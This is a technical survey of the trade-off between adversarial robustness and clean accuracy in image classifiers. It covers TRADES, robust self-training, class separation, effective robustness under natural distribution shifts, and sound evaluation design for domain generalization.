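Suppose y = 2x plus noise, where x and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1, and ε is 0.5.

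| Slope of the model | Ordinary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.7 | 1.09 | 3.59 |
| 1.42 | 1.34 | 3.48 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.66 |

A smaller slope makes the model less sensitive to changes in the input but less accurate on ordinary data. Models with slopes from 1.42 to 2 form the Pareto frontier, where reducing one error increases the other. Lowering the slope below 1.42 increases both errors.

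For classification, Mehrabi and colleagues consider linear classifiers and two classes with Gaussian inputs. Here the trade-off depends on how the adversary measures distance. If it uses Euclidean distance, and the features are independent with equal variance, one classifier has both the lowest ordinary error and the lowest worst-case error. If distance means the largest change to any single feature, a trade-off appears. (The paper treats the count of classification errors as a convex function of θ, which it is not, so its method may miss parts of the frontier. The result for Euclidean distance does not depend on this.)

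An attack that changes the input by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.6 can move the average of the 100 weak features by only 0.06, which lowers accuracy from 99.87% to 99.2%. The same data can therefore produce a severe trade-off or almost none, depending on the uncertainty set.

Mehrabi and colleagues also examined two-layer networks with a random, untrained first layer. Widening the network from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both errors, but the trade-off between them did not shrink. Their calculation is an approximation for small radii, and it may not apply to large networks in which every layer is trained.

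### Splitting robust error in two

An input counts as a robust error if some allowed perturbation makes the classifier wrong. Either the classifier was already wrong on the original input, or it was right but the input is close enough to the decision boundary for a perturbation to cross it. No input can belong to both groups, so

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

where the boundary error is the share of inputs in the second group. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an ordinary error of 12.7% and an error of 54.2% under the longer PGD attack, so its boundary error under that attack was 41.5%.

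*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses this split to design TRADES. It illustrates the conflict with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate between strips of width ε. A perfect classifier has no ordinary error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has no boundary, so its ordinary and robust errors are both 50%. If the objective is the ordinary error plus β times the boundary error, it equals β for the perfect classifier and 0.5 for the constant one, so the constant classifier has the lower objective when β exceeds 0.5.

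Wrong labels cause the conflict in this example. A perturbation can move an input into the next strip, where its original label is false, and the true answer then counts as a robust error. This also happens with photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels, and they call for attacks that take an image's validity into account. They studied test images, so they did not measure how much clean accuracy is lost by training on such images. Mismatched labels may also have contributed to the U-Net's higher clean error after training on adversarial prompts.

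Gradient descent cannot work directly with counts of errors, so TRADES replaces them with smooth losses:

minimise over θ the average of [ℓ(θ; x, y) + β × the maximum over δ of KL(f(x) || f(x + δ))]

Here f(x) is the network's predicted probabilities. The KL term pushes the decision boundary away from the data. It does not use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. The next table shows the effect of β for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under a 20-step PGD attack.

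| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 5. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

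TRADES can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. With a larger network and β = 1, Zhang and colleagues reached 88.6% and 49.1%, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same kind of attack. Setting β = 6 is still common for CIFAR-10, and *SORA* (2026) does so in all its TRADES experiments.

### Correctly labelled examples can raise the error

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) shows that extra training examples can reduce accuracy on the original distribution even when every label is correct and a perfect model exists. When there is little data, many models fit it equally well, and the extra examples can lead training to pick a worse one.

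Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + 2x₃, and a third feature, x₂, has no effect. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the label 2. Of all the linear rules that fit it, the one with the smallest parameters is y = 2x₃. This rule misses the effect of x₁. If the features are uncorrelated with mean 0, and x₁ has variance 1, the rule's mean squared error is 1.

Now add the example (1, 1, 0), with the correct label 1. The rule with the smallest parameters that fits both examples is y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 2x₃, because splitting the effect between x₁ and x₂ keeps the parameters small. If x₂ has variance 10, the error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75, almost three times what it was. If x₂ has variance 1, the error falls to 0.5. The extra example raises the error only because choosing the smallest parameters doesn't account for how much each feature varies. One more independent example would determine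 the rule and bring the error to zero.

The earlier paper *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) illustrates the same problem with a staircase-shaped function. A straight line fitted to a few points approximates the staircase fairly well. Training on small perturbations makes the model fit a flat step around each point, and when there are few points, the resulting curve can be far from the staircase elsewhere.

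Robust self-training reduces the damage by using unlabelled inputs:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with an ordinary loss and a robust loss on each.

In the linear example, the procedure finds the rule that fits both labelled examples and otherwise stays as close as possible to the ordinary model's predictions on typical inputs. A large coefficient on x₂ would change those predictions greatly, so the procedure assigns nearly all of the effect to x₁. The result is y = (10/11)x₁ + (1/11)x₂ + 2x₃, with an error of about 0.09, lower than that of either the ordinary or the augmented model.

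Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, self-training never gives a higher ordinary error than the model it started from. This is because the true rule satisfies the constraints, so moving the ordinary model to the nearest rule that satisfies them cannot take it further from the true rule.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs and a 20-step attack.

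| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| ERM with self-training | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| PGD with self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES with self-training | 89.7 | 63.1 |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, and self-training recovered 4.5 of them. However, the unlabelled photographs also helped ordinary training. When both methods use them, PGD training still has 4.6 points lower clean accuracy. The labels from the ordinary model matter too, since a method that used the unlabelled images only to make predictions stable had a clean accuracy of just 83.2%.

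Generated images can replace the unlabelled photographs. Gowal and colleagues, for example, sample images from a generator and label them with an ordinary classifier. This helps explain why generated data raised both clean and robust accuracy.

Training for robustness to some perturbations does not reduce clean accuracy. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts gave 95.0% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% from ordinary training. Self-training raised it to 95.8%.

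Adversarial training may reduce clean accuracy most at intermediate amounts of labelled data, which would explain two findings that seem to conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they used more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few examples, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the drop first grows and then shrinks as data is added. If the perturbations are large enough to change the true answer, the drop in that model remains even with unlimited data.

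### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off on common image datasets is not inherent. If images from different classes are always more than twice the attack limit apart, no image can be within the limit of images from two classes. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, and measured the smallest distance between images from different classes in each of four training sets.

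| Dataset | Attack limit | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

These distances leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. A CIFAR-10 image attacked within the limit stays within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from any other class. A classifier that picks the nearest class would therefore be right on every image, attacked or not. Yang and colleagues prove that whenever the classes are this far apart, such a classifier exists and its scores change only gradually as the input changes.

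The proof depends on the distance between classes across all possible images, but Yang and colleagues could measure it only for the images in the datasets. They acknowledge this gap, which matters because a sample can look well separated even when the trade-off is unavoidable, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. With 100 weak features and an attack limit of 0.6, the classes would need to be more than 1.2 apart. Two inputs from opposite classes are at least 2 apart if their strong features differ. If their strong features match, the inputs are within 1.2 of each other only if every weak feature is within 1.2 of its counterpart in the other input, and the chance of this is about 10⁻²⁵. A sample as large as CIFAR-10 would almost certainly appear well separated, yet no classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on this task can have more than 19% robust accuracy.

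Yang and colleagues reply that the Gaussian classes used by Tsipras and colleagues overlap, whereas real image classes seem not to. They may be right about real images, but measured distances between sampled images cannot establish it.

Their experiments give better evidence about the cause because they measure accuracy on the training images. A network that is too small should do badly even on those, while a network trained on too little data should do well on them and badly on new images. The MNIST networks below were trained using TRADES with β = 6, and the attack was ten-step PGD.

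| Network | Clean, training (%) | Clean, test (%) | Attacked, training (%) | Attacked, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 97.5 | 97.5 | 94.1 | 93.7 |
| MNIST, larger network | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ERM | 100 | 93.8 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 99.8 | 83.5 | 93.5 | 43.5 |

The smaller MNIST network could not fit its training images under TRADES, although ordinary training gave it 99.2% test accuracy. The larger network lost no clean accuracy at all, so limited capacity explains the loss on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted nearly all the clean training images and most of the attacked ones, but did much worse on new images. Limited capacity cannot be the main cause there. (A larger network might still generalise better.)

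If poor generalisation is the problem, methods that improve generalisation should reduce the loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which on SVHN raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, however, the best clean accuracy among the robust methods was only 86.4%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training with dropout. The separation of the classes does not explain why robust classifiers generalise so poorly, or how to train better ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

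### Choosing a point on the trade-off

The radius most directly controls how much accuracy is lost. In the regression example with a true slope of 2, the model with the lowest worst-case error at radius ε has an ordinary error of 1/(1 − ε²), as long as ε is below about 0.89. This error rises from 1 at a radius of 0 to 1.07 at 0.25, 1.33 at 0.5 and 2.29 at 0.75, so doubling the radius from 0.25 to 0.5 makes the added error about five times as large. Searching for distant cases can also mean neglecting data close to the original, which is how Volpi and colleagues explained their small losses in accuracy on USPS.

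Varying a penalty weight such as β traces a frontier at a fixed radius, but each point requires a new training run. Many recent methods instead vary the emphasis between examples. MART, for example, gives more weight to those the network misclassifies. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reviews other work that changes or reweights examples near the decision boundary, including work suggesting that learning the hardest adversarial examples too thoroughly damages the boundary. *Robust Alignment* itself aims to raise clean and robust accuracy together.

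Unlike changing the radius or the penalty, adding good generated images improves both standard and robust accuracy up to a point, so it moves the whole frontier outwards.

An ordinary network can also be combined with a robust one, for example by averaging their predicted probabilities with a weight of 0.25 on the ordinary network and 0.75 on the robust one. If an attack makes the ordinary network assign probability 1 to a wrong class, the combination is still right if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for that wrong class by more than 1/3. On a clean image where the ordinary network assigns probability 1 to the correct class, averaging corrects the robust network's mistake if its probability for the wrong class exceeds its probability for the correct class by less than 1/3. The method therefore works best when the robust network is confident on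 the attacked images it gets right and unconfident on the clean images it gets wrong.

*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) proves a robustness guarantee for such mixtures of an ordinary and a robust network when the robust network's probabilities change slowly as the input moves. Its measurements suggest that adversarially trained networks meet this condition fairly well. Changing the weights adjusts the balance between accuracy and robustness without retraining, but every prediction requires running both networks. A robust network with a weight of 0.5 or less cannot correct an ordinary network that is certain of a wrong class.

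### Measurements from 2026

Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network had 95.1% clean and 72.0% robust accuracy, but both figures are much lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their best network reached 70.0% clean and 37.4% robust accuracy with a million generated images. The next table shows their results for a ConvNeXt network on ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4.

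| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.9 | 49.4 |
| With diffusion features | 74.5 | 51.8 |
| With generated images | 74.4 | 54.3 |
| With both | 76.3 | 56.4 |

The diffusion features and the generated images each raised clean accuracy by about 2.5 points, so at least part of the original drop in accuracy was avoidable.

Huang and colleagues also counted how many independent directions in a network's features it needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The number was 14 after adversarial training and 42 when they added diffusion features. This suggests that adversarial training discards useful features, as Tsipras and colleagues' theory would predict. However, a network trained with generated images needed only 11, and such images also raise clean accuracy, so a network can recover clean accuracy without using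 more directions.

*VanillaBench* (2026) measures how much clean accuracy robust networks still lose compared with ordinary ones. One of the strongest ImageNet networks it covers, MeanSparse Swin-L, has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy, while the benchmark's ordinary reference has 93.6% clean accuracy. Differences in architecture account for some of the gap of almost 15 points, but the loss was still substantial when the benchmark compared networks with the same or a similar architecture. Progress has been much slower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

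## Whether the gains carry over to real shifts

Many tests so far have used shifts that researchers created by adding noise to images, computing attacks or generating random mazes. Success on such tests is weak evidence that a model will work in a new hospital or with a new camera, because the same people usually design both the training cases and the test. A team that thinks of fog and blur will train on similar effects and test on fog and blur, so shifts that nobody thought of are missing from both. A new hospital may have different scanners, patients and staining methods all at once, and nobody has a full list of the differences. Robustness may not extend even to new colours, as in Zimmerli and colleagues' experiments with coloured masks. A language model may also detect that a test was generated.

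### Effective robustness

A higher score on a shifted test set does not show that a method made a model more robust. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually do better on shifted data too, so a larger network or longer training can look like a robustness method. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore compare each model with an ordinary model of the same in-distribution accuracy:

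effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(in-distribution accuracy)

Here β is the expected accuracy on shifted data after ordinary training. Taori and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve to many models that had no special robustness training.

Suppose ordinary models lose 16 points on a shifted test set, whatever their in-distribution accuracy.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Expected shifted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
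|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| B | 80 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

Model B is still the better choice for this shifted data. If someone made A by applying a robustness method to B, the method lowered accuracy by 2 points on the data it was meant to help with. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy relative robustness. They argue that a useful method should improve both measures.

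### What 204 ImageNet models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with a robustness method such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data. Seven of the shifts were natural, meaning the test images were unmodified. One of these, ImageNetV2, came from repeating the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set.

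On ImageNetV2, in-distribution accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly for ordinary models. Among the more accurate models, those that beat the prediction were mainly ones trained on far more data, and their gains were small. Effective robustness, the margin over predicted accuracy, was 2.1 percentage points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. It was 1.1 for a network trained on 300 million images collected by Google, but −0.2 for another network that used the same collection. No other kind of intervention helped across several natural shifts.

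Data quantity alone does not explain these gains. Taori and colleagues cut the number of ImageNet training images by a factor of up to 32, or used only 125 of the 1,000 classes, and found that this changed accuracy but not effective robustness. They suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter, although effects that appear only in datasets larger than ImageNet could also explain the result.

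Adversarial training had a limited benefit on two of the natural tests, which take groups of similar video frames and score each model on the frame it handles worst. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one and 4.9 on the other. But for ResNet-50 networks, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points respectively, so the ordinary networks still classified more of the difficult frames correctly.

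Robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness on ImageNetV2 poorly. Among models with a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks.

ImageNet-R, the collection of drawings, sculptures and other renderings, was an exception. A network trained with AugMix and deep augmentation had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. An adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points and gained 5.7 points of relative robustness. These methods may help because they make a network rely less on fine texture, which differs greatly between photographs and drawings.

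A test built from one model's failures can be much easier for a slightly better model. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but for more accurate models, each additional point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Generated images chosen to defeat one classifier may have the same problem.

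The study included no DRO models, because Taori and colleagues knew of none pretrained on ImageNet, and it predates the text-to-image methods described above. It therefore provides a standard for judging those methods but doesn't show whether they meet it.

### Accuracy on old and new data

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and to other tasks, including classifying satellite images and wildlife photographs. On many shifts, plotting the models' accuracy on shifted data against their in-distribution accuracy gave close to a straight line. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of in-distribution data usually moved a model along the line rather than above it.

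The line is straightest after a probit transformation, which turns a percentage into a position on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7, a model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy should score 75.8% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% should score 91.9%. The drop shrinks from 8.3 to 5.8 points even though both models are on the line, so a smaller drop alone doesn't show that a method adds robustness.

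Miller and colleagues also found shifts without a clear line. The task in Camelyon17 is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Strong data augmentation reduced this variation but did not remove it. For CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation between models. It explained 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that it varied across pixels in the same pattern.

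Their theory suggests why adversarial tests can behave differently from real shifts. In it, two classes have Gaussian inputs, and the shift moves the class averages in a random direction. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a linear classifier's weights is typically about 0.01, so the movement barely affects any classifier. The shift acts mainly by changing the distance between the classes relative to the noise, which affects all classifiers alike and produces the line. An adversary who knows the weights can choose a direction with a cosine of 1, which has about 100 times the effect. Two classifiers on the same line can then have very different accuracies under attack.

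Pretraining can also move a model off the line if the pretraining data contain information about the shift. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the ordinary line for satellite images and a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set, but followed a different line on iWildCam. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning also left the ordinary line, and their accuracy dropped less between the old and new test sets.

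### Evidence on newer models

Controlling for in-distribution accuracy has continued to change conclusions since the studies of 2020 and 2021. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on controlled image changes that gradually become more severe. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their higher in-distribution accuracy explained the improvement. In one family of transformers, the correlation between model size and accuracy under shift was −0.36 after removing the effect of in-distribution accuracy.

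Zimmerli and colleagues separated the effect of the amount of training data from that of model size. A tenfold increase in data lowered attack success by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size still lowered it by 12.5. The attack success rate counts only images that a model classified correctly before the attack, but this does not control for differences in accuracy between models. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore be the benefit of accuracy that *CNS-Bench* found. Most of the attacks were also synthetic, so the study adds little evidence about natural shifts.

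Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can even have lower accuracy under shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data and irrelevant features can together produce this negative correlation. For instance, a model may use irrelevant features to memorise mislabelled examples, then make errors when those features change.

A misleading cue can also prevent good performance in some domains from carrying over to another. In Coloured MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label in two domains but has the opposite relation to the label in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well in the first two domains and badly in the third.

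Two studies of current models examine how well a model recognises that an input is unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared 54 models and found that in-distribution accuracy became a less reliable guide to this ability above about 75% on ImageNet, where the choice of pretraining data mattered more. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found a correlation between in-distribution accuracy and this ability of 0.38 for models up to the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, and −0.08 for models above it. Most models in the lower range had been trained adversarially. These results make it risky to assume that the older linear trends hold for strong pretrained models, but they do not measure accuracy on shifted data.

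The size of the loss also depends heavily on the shift. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), accuracy on one language task fell from 98% to 83% when the prompts changed language and to 71% when their wording changed. On another task, longer prompts lowered accuracy only from 97% to 96%. These figures do not compare models, so they cannot show effective robustness, but they do show that a result on one shift may reveal little about another.

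Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. If 90% of patients are healthy at both the old and the new hospital, a model that always predicts "healthy" is 90% accurate at both and appears perfectly robust. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies tabular data, therefore also compares models by macro F1, which gives each class equal weight. The model that always predicts "healthy" would score only 0.47 on this measure.

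### Adversarial training in unseen domains

*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) examined whether protection against attacks survives a real change of domain. Networks were trained on several domains and tested on another, using four standard image collections and Camelyon17. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Adversarial training weighted the losses on clean and PGD-perturbed images equally, with perturbations limited to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The next table gives accuracy in the unseen domains, with AutoAttack as the attack.

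| Dataset | ERM, clean (%) | Adversarial training, clean (%) | ERM, attacked (%) | Adversarial training, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2 | 75.3 | 0.3 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 58.9 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | 74.6 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1 | 27.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 0.1 | 61.0 |

Much of the protection against attacks carried over to unseen domains, except on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, where robust accuracy fell from 52.9% in the training domains to 4.0% in the unseen one. On every dataset, adversarial training gave lower clean accuracy in the unseen domain than ERM did, so ERM would have been the better choice for a designer worried about new cameras but not about attackers.

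In the medical experiment by Alhamoud and colleagues, adversarial training gave no visible help with the change of hospital itself. It lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points at both the training hospitals and the new one, so the networks trained with and without it each lost 3.9 points on moving to the new hospital. Alhamoud and colleagues present the result as promising because adversarial training raised robust accuracy at the new hospital from almost zero to 61% with only a small loss of clean accuracy. They suggest that the differences between hospitals may resemble small pixel changes.

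Visual similarity did not predict how well robustness carried over. Photographs were the PACS domain least similar to the others by FID, yet provable robustness carried over to them best.

### Choosing a model without the target data

Tuning a method's settings, such as the radius, for accuracy on the shifted test set can inflate its results. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much this matters with DomainBed, a testbed in which each method is trained on several domains and tested on a new one.

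Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven datasets, training 45,900 networks. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times. When they chose settings using held-out images from the training domains, empirical risk minimization (ERM) averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen domains, compared with 67.2% for the best method and 65.5% for Group DRO. ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on four datasets. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, which might also have helped the rival methods.

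The table shows how the selection rule changed the results. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to find features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM, average (%) | Best method, average (%) | ERM, Coloured MNIST (%) | IRM, Coloured MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from all training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
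| A training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the target domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Coloured MNIST, IRM appears to beat ERM by 18.2 points when IRM is tuned on the target domain and ERM on the training domains. The gain falls to 11.7 points when both are tuned on the target domain, and disappears when neither is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its settings. They also ask researchers to label any result that relied on the target domain and to limit how often a method can use it.

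*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) points out that a model chosen by its accuracy in the training domains may do badly in the new domain, because the validation images can contain the same misleading cues as the training images. Leaving out one training domain at a time comes closer to simulating a shift, but leaves less variety to train on. Leaving domains out lowered ERM's average by 3.2 points, about 2.5 of which came from Coloured MNIST alone.

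### Designing a sound test

Suppose a team generates images of fog and night to improve a wildlife classifier. The main test should use photographs from new camera sites, which also differ in ways the team didn't include in its prompts. Several sites are better than one, because even 10,000 photographs from a single new camera test only one change of camera. The team can choose its settings using cameras held back from the training sites, and should fix those settings before looking at any results from the new sites.

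The comparison models should have the same real images, computation and number of tuning trials as the adversarially trained model. If the search for hard cases triples the computation, the ordinarily trained model should also get three times the computation, through longer training or a larger network. Another comparison model should train on the same number of images from the same generator, without the adversarial search. On the electricity data, a baseline of this kind achieved most of GAS-DRO's average improvement.

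Suppose ordinary training scores 60% at the new sites. Extra computation raises this to 62%, generated images without a search to 66%, and images from the adversarial search to 67%. The full method gains 7 points, but only one comes from the search.

The team should also report accuracy separately on the original distribution, generated shifts and real shifts, because an average can hide where the gain occurred. The depth experiments by Yeo and colleagues, which tried prompts made of random embeddings as well as adversarial prompts, illustrate this problem.

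| Extra training data | Error on clean images | Error on common corruptions | Error on Replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 4.93 | 5.38 |
| Random prompts | 2.38 | 4.96 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial prompts | 2.49 | 4.36 | 5.12 |

The search made a large difference on artificial corruptions. On Replica, a separate dataset, random prompts produced almost the same improvement and raised the error on clean images less. (Anchored adversarial prompts did slightly better on Replica, but the comparison lacks random prompts with the same anchoring.)

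The team should train several ordinary models of different sizes to estimate the baseline β. If the models' accuracies do not form a clear line, as on Camelyon17, effective robustness is not a reliable measure, and the team should report each method's accuracy on the shifted data over many training runs instead.

### Two ways the target can leak into training

Unlabelled target images can leak information when they steer the generator, as the iWildCam test images did for Yeo and colleagues. The generator learns which backgrounds, lighting and camera angles to produce, even without labels. A written description of the target can also leak information. On Waterbirds, the text guidance came from ALIA's summaries of the target setting.

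Steering the generator with unlabelled images from the target domain is a form of domain adaptation, so a fair comparison gives the other methods the same images. To test whether the training prepares a model for unknown sites, researchers can steer the generator with images from some new cameras and measure the model's accuracy on images from other new cameras.

Leakage can also occur before the experiment begins, if the generator's pretraining images resemble the target data. Stable Diffusion's training images came from the web and may include many animals at night or birds on unusual backgrounds. Generated images pass some of that information to the classifier, so a gain may come from this extra data and not from the search. This may be why a generator trained on all of ImageNet helped much more on TinyImageNet than one trained on TinyImageNet alone.

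Pretrained classifiers raise the same problem. The target domain is supposed to be unseen, but *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from many photographs before it is tested on photographs as the "unseen" domain.

Such a gain is useful to someone whose future data resemble the pretraining images, but it may not extend to a new medical scanner whose images have never been on the web. To tell the two cases apart, researchers can train the generator only on the original training data, or test on images that are private or were taken after the generator's training data ended. If they want to keep the large generator, they can compare its benefit with that of pretraining a classifier on the same collection.
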